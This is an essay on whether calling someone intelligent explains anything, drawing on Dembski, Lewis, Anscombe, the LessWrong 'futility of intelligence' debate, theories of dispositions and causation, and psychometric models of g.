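The cranes don't prove that there are no skyhooks. Biologists have only partial accounts of many steps in the evolution of the human mind, and someone could always propose a skyhook to fill a gap. But if we accept a crane, we can investigate what made it possible, whereas a skyhook leaves nothing further to investigate.

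The farmer's foresight differs from the seed's because she can plan for a slope that none of her ancestors dug. Wright called such mental acts "truly prophetic" and said that nothing in natural selection is like them. But he also thought that they draw on past experience, which the mind reproduces and varies. The farmer has watched water run down many slopes, and she can imagine a route and reject it before she digs, whereas natural selection eliminates a poor variation only when the seed carrying it dies.

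### What is left when law and chance fail

Wallace inferred an intelligent guide because he thought that natural selection could not do the job. In *The Design Inference* (1998), the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. As the National Center for Science Education explains, his "explanatory filter" has three steps:

1. If natural laws make an event highly probable, put it down to regularity.
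2. If its probability is intermediate, put it down to chance.
3. If its probability is low and it also fits a "specification", put it down to design. If it fits none, put it down to chance.

A specification is, roughly, a pattern that we can describe independently of the event. Suppose an archaeologist finds the farmer's channel a thousand years later. It runs along a hillside at a steady slope and loops around buried rock. Streams don't normally do that, and a landslip would be very unlikely to produce that shape. The shape also fits a pattern she can describe independently, because it is what an irrigation channel needs. So she correctly concludes that someone dug it.

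Dembski and others apply the same reasoning to organisms. Their best-known example is the bacterial flagellum, a whip-like tail that rotates. In a passage that Rosenhouse (2022) quotes in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book*, Dembski insists that design arguments use mathematics but are fallible, like all empirical arguments.

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, object that the filter establishes design only by eliminating the alternatives, with no estimate of how probable the evidence would be if someone had designed it. Sober holds that scientists can test a theory only against rival theories, according to *Critical Notice*, a review of one of his later books.

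One of Dembski's own examples shows why this matters. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and a county clerk in New Jersey, was supposed to decide at random which party came first on the ballot. The Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. With a fair draw, the chance of exactly that result is 41/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 54 billion. If Caputo instead gave his own party a 98% chance of coming first each time, the chance is 41 × 0.98⁴⁰ × 0.02, or about 37%. The result is roughly 20 billion times more probable under that kind of cheating than under a fair draw, so it is excellent evidence for cheating over a fair draw.

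We can do this calculation because we know what a dishonest Democrat would want. We know nothing comparable about an unnamed designer of flagella. He might have wanted bacteria to swim, wanted them to stay put, or had no interest in them. Unless we add assumptions about his aims and abilities, we can't say how probable the flagellum would be if someone designed it. Socrates had the same problem with Anaxagoras's Mind.

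In a reply on Metanexus, Dembski defends elimination as an extension of the statistician R. A. Fisher's tests, in which a researcher rejects a chance hypothesis if the result falls in a chosen region. But if we reject the hypothesis of a fair draw this way, we still don't know whether the clerk cheated, the equipment was faulty or someone miscopied the records. To conclude that the clerk cheated, we have to compare these possibilities.

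Elimination also depends on how complete our list of natural explanations is. In 1800 the filter would have classified an eye as designed, since no known law made eyes probable and it was absurd to think that one had come together by chance. Darwin's explanation, which wasn't yet on the list, combines chance in how offspring vary with regularity in which of them survive, so anyone who tests for law and chance one at a time is likely to miss it.

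When Wallace explained the human brain by a superior intelligence, he gave naturalists nothing to test that was comparable to his earlier prediction about caterpillars. Darwin had asked him why some caterpillars are so brightly coloured when birds eat caterpillars. Wallace reasoned from natural selection that the bright ones must taste bad and that their colours warn birds off. In 1867 he asked naturalists to check. Wright reports that two of them tested the prediction with birds, reptiles and spiders, and fully confirmed it within about two years.

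### Whether caused thoughts deserve trust

The argument from reason doesn't depend on gaps in biology. C. S. Lewis gave a well-known version in *Miracles* (1947):

1. We shouldn't trust a belief if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, meaning that nature is all there is, then irrational causes fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, we shouldn't trust any belief, including the belief in naturalism.

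If we learn that a fever caused a man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning him, we stop treating the belief as evidence of poison. Lewis thought naturalists must treat all their own beliefs this way.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to him at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club in 1948. She pointed out that "irrational" covers two things. A fever is a bad source of beliefs because we know feverish people often believe false things. An event in a nerve is merely non-rational, as a stone is, and we have no such evidence against nerves in general. She also distinguished the reasons for a belief from its causes. If someone asks why the farmer thinks water will run to the valley floor, we might give her reason, that the stream lies higher, or we might describe her brain. Even a complete description of her brain could leave open whether her reasoning was any good, because we have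 to look at the reasoning to find that out.

Lewis took this seriously enough to rewrite the chapter for a new edition in 1960. He now granted that "because" has two senses, but argued that both must apply when someone reasons. If the farmer really reasons, seeing that the stream lies higher has to be what makes her believe that the water will run down. If her nerves alone produce the belief, the good reason seems to make no difference.

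Anscombe thought this version was much better, and it does need a further answer. A pocket calculator displays 12 when we enter 5 + 7, and its circuits fully explain why. But an engineer chose those circuits to follow the rules of addition, and would have changed them if the display had read 13. So the fact that 5 + 7 is 12 helps explain why the calculator has those circuits. A brain that learned about water by making mistakes could depend on the facts in a similar way. Lewis could reply that the calculator had an intelligent engineer, so it matters whether selection and learning can do the engineer's job without one.

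Alvin Plantinga argued from 1993 onwards that if naturalism and evolution are both true, we can't rely on our minds to form true beliefs. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, he said, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. He imagines an early human called Paul who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul survives just as well as someone who is sensibly afraid. If evolution didn't select for true beliefs, each belief might be as likely to be false as true. The chance that at least three quarters of a thousand independent beliefs would be true is then less than 1 in 10⁵⁷. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two.

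The weak point is the word "independent". Paul will also run away from his dog when he wants to pet it, and from his children when he wants to hug them. To stay alive and keep his family, he would need a different lucky mistake for each situation, and we have already seen that such a list quickly becomes too long for any brain to store. He would need to store much less if he had a roughly true idea of how running and petting work.

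Plantinga replies that some false beliefs are harmless in every situation. Suppose Paul thinks everything is a witch, so that a tiger is a dangerous witch and an apple is a tasty one. These beliefs are strictly false, yet he gets by well. But he is still right about which things will eat him and which he can eat. Similarly, a farmer who thinks a spirit pulls the stream downhill will still dig at the right bend.

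So evolution gives us some reason to trust our beliefs about slopes and tigers, but much less reason to trust our beliefs about spirits or the ultimate nature of things. That is a fair warning to naturalists, because naturalism is a belief about the ultimate nature of things. It also applies to theologians, who can say that God made our minds reliable but have to use those minds to reach that conclusion.

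### Two meanings of "outside nature"

John Stuart Mill's essay "On Nature", published in 1874, distinguishes two senses of "nature", which helps with all these arguments. The word can mean all the powers in the world and everything that happens through them, or only what happens without deliberate human action. A plough is natural in the first sense, since iron and soil behave as they always do, but not in the second.

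Mill observed that people do surprisingly little when they make things. They move objects, and the properties of the objects produce the result. The farmer moved earth and stones, and the water ran down by itself. Mill added that the intelligence that plans such movements is itself a power of nature.

"Intelligence is outside nature" can mean that it is supernatural, or only that its products are artificial. The second claim is true and consistent with science, but the first conflicts with what physiologists and evolutionary biologists say about brains. Without the farmer's plan, rain and gravity left the valley dry, but she was as much a part of nature, in Mill's wide sense, as the rain was.

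Several of the arguments are stronger when read as claims about artifice. Wallace was right that maize and dray-horses would probably never have appeared without people who wanted them. But the breeders in his comparison were animals, and so part of nature. Wallace partly recognized this, since he allowed that the higher intelligences might be part of the laws of nature. In that case, the guiding intelligence he proposed would be a very clever breeder, and we would need the same kind of evidence for it as for any other breeder.

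Dembski's reasoning also works for channels and ballots, where we know enough about the possible culprits to compare them. He could argue that whenever we learn the history of something that passes his filter, it turns out to be the work of an intelligent being. But those beings were all people, or things people had made, so the pattern supports a designer with a body and a brain.

Descartes noticed that a person can deal with situations nobody prepared her for. This ability is still a good way to tell a thinker from a clock, even though a machine may have it too. The argument from reason leaves us with Anscombe's point that we could not learn from a complete account of the farmer's brain whether she had reasoned well. We need to describe both her brain and the quality of her reasoning, but both can be descriptions of the same woman.

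The weaker reading helps Anaxagoras least, because his Mind existed before there was anyone to make anything. He may still have been right that a cause can start small and end up changing a great deal, as with the farmer's first cut in the bank, which was about as wide as her spade.

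## Whether "because it was intelligent" explains anything

Molière's last play, *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), ends with a mock examination in which doctors ask a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a sleep-inducing power, and they applaud. When the farmer's neighbours say she found the right bend because she is intelligent, they may be giving the same kind of answer. Geach's complaint about magnetised iron was a version of this joke, and Anaxagoras's critics said something similar about Mind.

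### When a sleeping power explains something

The candidate's answer is poor because the doctors already knew that opium puts people to sleep and wanted to know why. A sleep-inducing power is just some property that puts people to sleep, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we learn little or nothing from the answer about why opium does so.

The same words can answer a different question well. Suppose a woman comes home at noon and finds her husband asleep in his chair. He might be drunk, or tired after sitting up with a sick child. If the doctor tells her that he has taken opium, and that opium makes people sleep, she knows which bottle to lock away. She still doesn't know how the drug works, but she only wanted to know what had put him to sleep.

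People often took opium dissolved in alcohol, so someone might have wondered which of the two made them sleep. The claim that it was the opium could have been wrong, and a dose of alcohol alone would have tested it. In the early nineteenth century, the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner looked for what he called the *principium somniferum*, the sleep-making principle, and isolated the substance we now call morphine. The phrase explained nothing about sleep, but it fairly described what he was looking for.

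Some philosophers turn Molière's joke into a general argument, which McKitrick calls the analyticity argument. By definition, something with a disposition will behave in the relevant way under suitable conditions. But causes don't produce their effects through the meanings of words, so the disposition can't be a cause. The last step is weak. "Whatever woke me woke me" is true because of what the words mean, but if the church bell woke me, the bell still caused me to wake. As the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out, we can describe a real cause in a way that makes the causal statement trivial. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect some explanations to be uninformative, but not to think that dispositions have no effects.

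"Because she is intelligent" is nearly useless as an answer to "Why do intelligent people find good routes for channels?" It is more useful as an answer to "Why did the farmer dig there?", since she might have dug there because the soil was soft or because somebody told her to. It also implies more than the one act it explains. If the farmer is intelligent, we should expect her to cope when the channel blocks, whereas a power to cause sleep leads us to expect only sleep. The explanation is informative to the extent that it excludes other explanations we took seriously and leads us to expect something we haven't yet seen.

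### Replacing the word with "magic"

*The Futility of Intelligence*, by XiXiDu, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, which is about reasoning and AI, attacks the word "intelligence". XiXiDu adapted it almost line by line from Yudkowsky's essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). Yudkowsky was tired of hearing that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon", as if that explained it. He didn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another if they had a detailed model of how, as physicists do when they derive chemistry from the interactions of atoms. But he objected to "emergence" as an explanation by itself, because accepting it doesn't help anyone predict anything new.

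XiXiDu thinks people use "intelligence" in the same way. He would let us say that a machine is thinking about how to sort a list, as long as we name the procedure it follows. But he doesn't accept the claim that an artificial intelligence would have an advantage because of its intelligence. He offers two exercises to show that such claims are empty.

One way to test whether "intelligence" explains anything is to delete the word. Suppose someone forecasts that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world with it. XiXiDu thinks the forecast loses nothing if we say only that the AI will invent nanotechnology and take over the world with it. Another test is to replace the word with "magic", so that "superhuman intelligence uses the internet to gain control of machinery" becomes "superhuman magic uses the internet to gain control of machinery". He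 thinks both sentences fit exactly the same outcomes.

Deleting a word from a sentence is a poor way to test whether it explains anything. Suppose a woman uses her strong grip to twist the lid off a jar. If we delete the grip, we still know that she twisted off the lid, but not why she managed it when everyone else at the table had failed. Similarly, a commenter on XiXiDu's post objected that the test seems to work because the original sentence already includes the AI's plan. If we say instead that the AI will use its intelligence to do something none of us can foresee, the word "intelligence" adds information, because very few of the countless unforeseeable actions would lead to taking over the world, and the AI would need some ability to find them.

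The comparison with magic is more serious because it concerns what a claim rules out. A magician in a story can do anything the author likes. An intelligent general should do worse if we hide the enemy's position from him, and no better than anyone else at guessing coin tosses. So "intelligence" rules out somewhat more than "magic" does. But a speaker who never mentions such limits, and credits intelligence with whatever the story requires, is using the word as if it meant "magic".

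The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten and was then posting as Yvain. He compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out that it had a head start, that it cheated, or that the other animals weren't trying. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" distinguishes a gifted tactician from a general who had more soldiers, better weapons or good luck. The American Civil War general Robert E. Lee won at Chancellorsville in 1863 with roughly half as many men as his opponent, so greater numbers can't explain that victory. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* uses the same argument to defend "emergent", the word Yudkowsky originally criticized, as informative because it excludes something. For example, calling a brain's consciousness emergent implies that the brain's parts are not themselves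 conscious.

Yvain added that an explanation needn't go down to the lowest level. We could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, and perhaps Lee's intelligence by the connections in his brain, but nobody explains the First World War by the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's head. In his view, an explanation is mysterious only when it explains something by something else on the same level.

This last criterion doesn't seem quite right. Being fast and winning races are on much the same level, yet a cheetah's speed is a good explanation of why it wins, because we can time the cheetah when it isn't racing. For Lee's intelligence to explain his victories equally well, we would need some way to assess it apart from those victories.

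In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, XiXiDu concedes that "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but denies that anyone can use so vague a concept to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. He compares it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ron Moore, one of the writers, they would have a character "tech the tech" to get out of trouble, and consultants would supply the technical words later. A commenter thought this went too far, and argued that telling someone her lost keys exist doesn't help her find them but isn't meaningless, because if they had been destroyed she could stop looking.

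In the original thread, Yvain tried to support the forecast by comparing species. He argued that a dog would make a terrible general, even if someone read it all of Clausewitz, and so would a chimpanzee or a five-year-old. Humans didn't evolve a separate ability for submarine warfare, so he credited our advantage to general intelligence and expected the pattern to continue above the human level. His critic replied that it depends on the task. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so anyone with a complete table of good moves could draw with a superintelligence. The table is like the book of channels, but checkers is small enough that we can imagine having one.

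Yvain seems right about explanations of the past and XiXiDu about forecasts. If we know only that an unfamiliar animal is "very fast", we can understand why it won a race, but we can't predict its margin in the next one. For a cheetah, we can work out the margin from its speed in kilometres per hour. Nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence from which to work out what a general or a machine will conquer.

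### Four wins in a row

Another participant in the thread asked how we could tell skill from luck. If a general wins because he has more soldiers, we can count them. If he wins through better technology, we can measure how fast his guns fire and how quickly his supplies arrive. But the commenter could think of no better way to measure tactical ability than making generals fight one another repeatedly, much as chess players earn their ratings. A general who wins four seemingly even battles may explain afterwards why his genius made each victory inevitable, and such explanations are easy to believe, but one in sixteen equally competent generals would have the same record by chance.

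The commenter was alluding to a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the atomic bomb. In one version, they agree that a great general is one who wins five battles in a row, and that a few per cent of generals are great. Fermi then points out that if every battle were a coin toss, 1 in 32 generals, or about 3%, would win five in a row.

Fermi's arithmetic doesn't rule out that a few per cent of generals really are better than the rest. To judge a particular general, we also need to know how common skill is. Suppose that 10 generals out of 1,000 are skilled and always win evenly matched battles, while the other 990 have a 50% chance of winning each one. After four such battles each, all 10 skilled generals have perfect records, but so do about 62 of the others. A general with four straight wins therefore has about a 14% chance of being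 skilled.

If half of all generals were skilled, the same record would make the probability that this one was skilled 16/17, or about 94%. A commenter in the thread made the same assumption and got roughly the same answer, 93%. Whether 1% or 50% of generals are skilled, four wins multiply the odds of skill by 16, because a skilled general is certain to win all four and an unskilled one would do so by luck one time in sixteen. The answers differ only because the starting odds are 1 to 99 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second.

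It is also generous to assume that skilled generals always win. If they win 70% of even battles, the same record is weaker evidence:

| Unbroken record | Skilled generals' rate of winning | Chance of skill if half of generals are skilled | Chance of skill if 1% are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wins | 100% | 94% | 14% |
| 4 wins | 70% | 79% | 4% |
| 10 wins | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10 wins | 70% | 97% | 23% |

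In the last column, a general whose skill gives him a 70% chance of winning each battle would need 14 wins in a row before we should think him more likely skilled than lucky. Very few generals fight 14 even battles, and one with that much skill would still have less than a 1% chance of winning them all. So a record of victories will often be too short to show whether a general was skilled or lucky.

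Most battles have a winner, so if enough generals fight, some will have impressive records even if none has any special ability. If 100 generals each fight four battles decided by coin toss, the chance that at least one wins all four is more than 99%. The commenter compared this with investment companies that start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors.

Luck and intelligence are also not the only possibilities. Two armies may look equal although one has better maps, a more reliable second-in-command or an opponent who panics. The general's record would then come from a lasting advantage other than his intelligence. Even if it came from his own ability, he might be good only at tactics. As another commenter noticed, calling him intelligent leaves out what he did differently from his rivals, and an officer who wanted to learn from him would ask about that.

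So the explanation needs evidence other than the victories. Commenters suggested checking how other generals rated his tactics, how well he did at war games and at the military academy, and whether anything obviously lucky had happened, such as a meteorite landing on the enemy's headquarters. One recommended comparing predictions recorded in advance with what happened, since a lucky outcome is much less likely to match a detailed plan than to fit a good story told afterwards.

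Even a modest test of this kind can make a large difference. Suppose that 80% of skilled generals would pass a certain war game and only 10% of the others would. If a general with four straight wins passes it, the odds that he is skilled go up by another factor of 8. If 1% of generals are skilled and skilled generals always win, the chance that he is skilled rises from 14% to about 56%. But this works only if the game's judges haven't heard about his victories. If they mark him generously because of those victories, they are counting the same four wins twice.

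A better test would remove the other advantages. In duplicate bridge, different players play the same hands, so a pair that does worse than another in the same seats can't blame the cards. War games could do the same if the generals swapped armies and fought again. If one general keeps winning with either army, the general, not the army, makes the difference. For the farmer, we have only one green valley, which is like having one victory, so how she worked is better evidence. A lucky digger could have cut the bank at the right bend, but he would have had no reason to search for the hump before digging round it. Altman's test for an intelligent act requires ruling out chance, and observations like this help us do that.

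### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky himself uses "intelligence" in predictions, so he needs to explain what it adds. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. To guess either player's move in a given position, he can only pick the one that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player may therefore seem to make no difference to what he expects.

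But he does expect a different ending, with most of the probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. The prediction is vague about which of the huge number of winning positions Kasparov will reach, but there are also a huge number of positions that would count against it. Someone who knew nothing about either player would have no reason to favour one of them.

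Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident enough of reaching the airport that he has arranged his day around it. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but not where in the city they started. Anaxagoras never gave comparable information about Mind's aims.

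Chess ratings let us quantify such predictions. In the usual Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. The ratings come from earlier games, often against other people, so we aren't using the result of this game to explain itself. They measure skill at chess, so we need further evidence before we call the player intelligent in any wider sense.

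A commenter on the rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave in the same way. We can't predict any one toss, but we can be confident that about half of many tosses will be heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. This is correct, so an unpredictable path to a predictable end can't be what distinguishes intelligence. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* used a pinball machine to suggest a difference. If we know the chance that the ball bounces each way at each point, we can work out that it will reach the bottom, but to predict Kasparov's win we have to know that he is trying to win.

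This isn't quite right. If we knew the probability of every move by both players in every possible position, we could work out Kasparov's chances without mentioning his aims. But nobody has such a list, and we can do without one by thinking about what he wants. Dennett had this sort of shortcut in mind when he wrote about patterns.

The more important difference is that the driver corrects for disruptions and the coin doesn't. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a fair coin is no more likely to land tails than before. The share of heads moves back towards half only because later tosses outnumber the early ones. If Yudkowsky's friend finds a road closed, he takes another, and the turns he makes after that depend on where the airport is. When we call him a competent driver, we predict that he will reach the airport despite many possible changes to his route, and that prediction would fail if he drove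 into the barrier.

### Whether the disposition does any of the work

So far, "because she is intelligent" can give us information, and we can test it. Someone could accept this and still deny that her intelligence caused anything. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, after all. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave a general argument of this kind in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). For a fragile glass that breaks when someone knocks it, the argument runs:

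1. If the glass is fragile and the world is deterministic, then knocking it guarantees that it will break, so there must be something about the glass that, with the knock, is enough to cause the breaking. This is the causal basis of its fragility.
2. The fragility isn't the same property as its basis. Some fragile things have an irregular atomic structure and others have weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical with both of these, they would be identical with each other, and they aren't.
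3. The basis is all we need, as far as the glass's own properties go, to explain the breaking causally. In their words, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do".
4. So the fragility does nothing.

The argument also applies to intelligence. If people with differently organised brains can be equally intelligent, as Barack and Jaegle argue, then intelligence isn't identical with any one kind of brain organisation, and premise 2 holds. It would follow that the farmer's brain organisation caused everything we credit to her intelligence, and her intelligence caused none of it. Barack and Jaegle wouldn't welcome this conclusion, since they think systems with dispositions can make things happen, but their argument about varied brains helps support it.

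Armstrong would deny premise 2, since on his account the disposition just is its basis. He can say that one structure plays the role of fragility in this glass and another does in that glass, but then it is hard to say what all fragile things have in common. Stephen Mumford tries to keep both the identity and something that all fragile things share. He thinks that this glass's fragility is identical with this glass's structure, although fragility in general isn't identical with any one structure. Similarly, the farmer's intelligence would be the organisation of her brain, her grandmother's would be the organisation of a different brain, and both would have had effects. Prior complained that it isn't clear what a glass's "instance" of a property is if one instance can belong to two different properties.

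The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects instead to the assumption that an event can't have two sufficient causes at once. When a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock may have been enough to break it. Such cases are common, so finding one sufficient cause doesn't rule out another. This seems a good reply, but the rock isn't a very good model for intelligence. Its halves are separate parts, and either could have hit the window without the other, whereas the farmer's intelligence isn't an extra part alongside her brain.

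McKitrick makes the more basic reply that we can't decide whether dispositions do causal work until we say what causal work is. She finds that the most plausible accounts give no clear reason to think that dispositions are irrelevant to what they explain. If the argument of Prior and her colleagues succeeded, it would also apply to speed. Being able to run fast is a disposition with its basis in the cheetah's muscles, so the cheetah's ability would have done nothing in the race. Anyone who still says that cheetahs win because they are fast can also say that generals win because they are intelligent.

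### Boiling water and red targets

Jackson later worked out, with Philip Pettit, how a property could explain an event without causing it. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they describe a closed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule caused the crack by hitting the glass at a particular spot and breaking a bond. But because the water was boiling, some molecule was bound to hit the glass hard enough to crack it. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs" for the cracking, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits produce.

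On this account, the farmer's intelligence explains the channel but didn't produce it. Certain events in her brain made her think of the trough of water and moved her hands. If those events hadn't occurred, others probably would have, and she might have checked her levels with pegs and string instead. Someone who could list every event in her brain would know exactly how she dug the channel, but might miss that she would have managed it another way. Calling her intelligent adds this information, though her intelligence only made success likely and didn't guarantee it.

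This doesn't fully answer Molière, because opium's sleeping power also programs for sleep, since anything with that power has some property that brings sleep on. So we can't use programming alone to separate good explanations from bad ones. Jackson and Pettit help explain how a disposition can be relevant at all, but we still have to ask how much we learn from citing it.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the second factor by any other route. For Woodward, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different, so explanations can be better or worse by degrees. If we are told that morphine "has a sleeping power", we learn only that a man who took it would have stayed awake without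 that power. A pharmacologist who knows which receptors morphine acts on can also say what a double dose would do, and why another drug that blocks those receptors would wake him. "She is intelligent" falls between these two explanations, but much closer to the sleeping power.

Woodward also disagrees with Prior and her colleagues about what does the causing. He uses Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle and it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, but a crimson one would have done just as well and a green one wouldn't, so it is more accurate to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo concludes that a mental event can be a better candidate for the cause than its physical basis. Likewise, if we altered some details of the farmer's brain but left her able to work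 out where water will run, she would still dig at the bend. If we took away that ability, she probably wouldn't. By this standard, her intelligence is a real cause of the green valley, and a better candidate than the exact state of her neurons.

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's original definition doesn't support this verdict. The definition requires us to hold other relevant factors fixed during an intervention, but nobody could change the farmer's intelligence while leaving everything in her brain as it was. Woodward replied that we shouldn't try to hold fixed the things that make up the factor we are changing. This seems reasonable, since nobody would ask what happens to a shopper's hands when we take away her pair of gloves but leave her both gloves. Someone who already believes that only the basis causes anything may still think that Woodward changed the definition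 to get the answer he wanted.

An intervention on intelligence has to change only intelligence, which is difficult in practice. A blow to the head might make the farmer less intelligent, but it would also hurt her balance and patience, so a dry valley afterwards would prove little. It may not even be clear what counts as changing her intelligence. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a similar problem with cholesterol in 2004. Doctors once measured total cholesterol and asked how it affected the heart, but the total includes more than one kind of cholesterol, and the kinds have different effects. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind we raise. If intelligence is also a total of several abilities, improving the farmer's memory and improving her judgement of slopes might both make her more intelligent, but perhaps only one would have made the valley green.

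## Whether the word names one capacity or many

The effect of changing someone's total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol changes. Intelligence may be a similar total, depending on how people's mental abilities are connected.

The main evidence goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many countries and between almost any two mental tests, and they call it the positive manifold. Exceptions are rare enough to be surprising. One is a group of Kenyan children among whom greater skill with herbal remedies went with lower scores in English vocabulary.

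So a farmer who reads slopes well is also somewhat more likely than her neighbours to bargain well over wool. She may use the same ability for both, but several quite different arrangements of abilities would produce the same pattern.

### How g comes out of the scores

Suppose psychologists give four tests to a large group of people and find these correlations:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
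|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.30 |

Spearman noticed that one number per test can reproduce a whole table like this. If vocabulary gets 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and memory 0.5, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists call these numbers loadings and interpret each as the test's correlation with a single unseen quantity, g. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in people's scores on that test that goes with g, which is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for memory and about 44% on average across the four tests. To estimate one person's g, we take a weighted average of her scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings.

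Real tables never fit this neatly. Two vocabulary tests will correlate more than their loadings predict, so most psychologists now place a few broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between g and the separate tests. They also use computers to find the single weighted total that accounts for the most variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this total typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. It also cites evidence that the g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the g from a very different set. This is good evidence that g doesn't depend much on who chose the tests.

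Factor analysis summarizes the correlations among test scores, and it would do the same for the prices of bread, rent and petrol. Its result therefore isn't evidence about what g is.

### Four ways to get the same correlations

Spearman suspected a common cause, a sort of mental energy that people use for every task. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who spent decades defending the importance of g, thought the cause might be how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information. Others have proposed a network that links the front of the brain with the parietal lobes further back. If any of these is right, intelligence has something like the single causal basis that fragility has in glass, and improving that basis should improve everything that depends on it.

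Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests can correlate without a common cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements, which might be habits, facts or connections between nerves. People differ in how good each element is, and having one good element makes no other more likely to be good. A vocabulary test uses a random 600 elements, and a person's score is the total of those 600. A puzzle test uses its own random 600. About 60% of the elements in the first test, or 360, will also be in the second. Because the elements vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between the tests equals the share of each test's elements that the other also uses. That is 360/600, or 0.6, which is fairly high for two mental tests.

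If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, they correlate at about √(p × q). Tests that used 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements would therefore give exactly the table above. A psychologist who looked only at the table could not tell whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn made the same point much more generally in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009).

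People in Thomson's model arguably do have a general capacity. Some have better elements overall, and a test that uses 60% of the elements correlates with a person's total at about 0.77. A realist could call this total "intelligence", and people with more of it would tend to do better at everything. But to raise it, someone would have to improve many separate elements. The weaker part of the model is its assumption that tests sample elements at random. A brain injury can take away a person's speech but leave her able to find her way around a town, which suggests that tests with similar content use elements that belong together.

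Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they help one another as a child grows. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow an argument. In the simplest version, two abilities have unrelated natural limits, and each ends up at its own limit plus 30% of the level the other reaches. The adult abilities then correlate at (2 × 0.3)/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. With ten abilities, each needs to gain only 8% of the level of each of the other nine to produce correlations of about 0.58. So g could be a result of development rather than one of its causes.

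Kovacs and Conway's account is closer to Thomson's. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), they argue that each test uses several mental processes. Some are specific to words, numbers or shapes. Others, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, are used in nearly every test. The overlap is therefore not random, and the widely used processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose a question requires both knowing certain words and keeping track of three conditions. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the words and a 50% chance of keeping track will get it right 45% of the time, and a perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 50%.

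On this theory g is an index. A price index rises when bread, rent and petrol get more expensive, but it doesn't cause those increases. It is still useful because it summarizes many prices at once. Those prices may also rise from a common cause, such as a government printing too much money, so calling g an index doesn't by itself rule out Spearman's explanation. We have to look for a common cause separately.

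### Evidence beyond the correlations

One way to separate the models is to follow people as they develop. If abilities help one another, a teenager with a large vocabulary should gain more in reasoning than her current reasoning score would predict, and the reverse should also hold. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests of vocabulary and reasoning twice, about a year and a half apart. Both predictions held, and a model in which the abilities helped each other fitted the changes better than one in which g drove them. This is probably the best direct evidence for van der Maas's account. But it covers only two abilities, and an unmeasured factor, such as a good school, could explain both a large starting vocabulary and faster gains in reasoning.

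Another way is to change something and see which scores move. Schooling is the obvious candidate, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates of its effect from 42 sets of data, with more than 600,000 people in all. The estimates came from three designs:

| Design | Gain in IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same score as children but left school at different ages | about 1.2 |
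| Compare people before and after a law raised the leaving age | about 2.1 |
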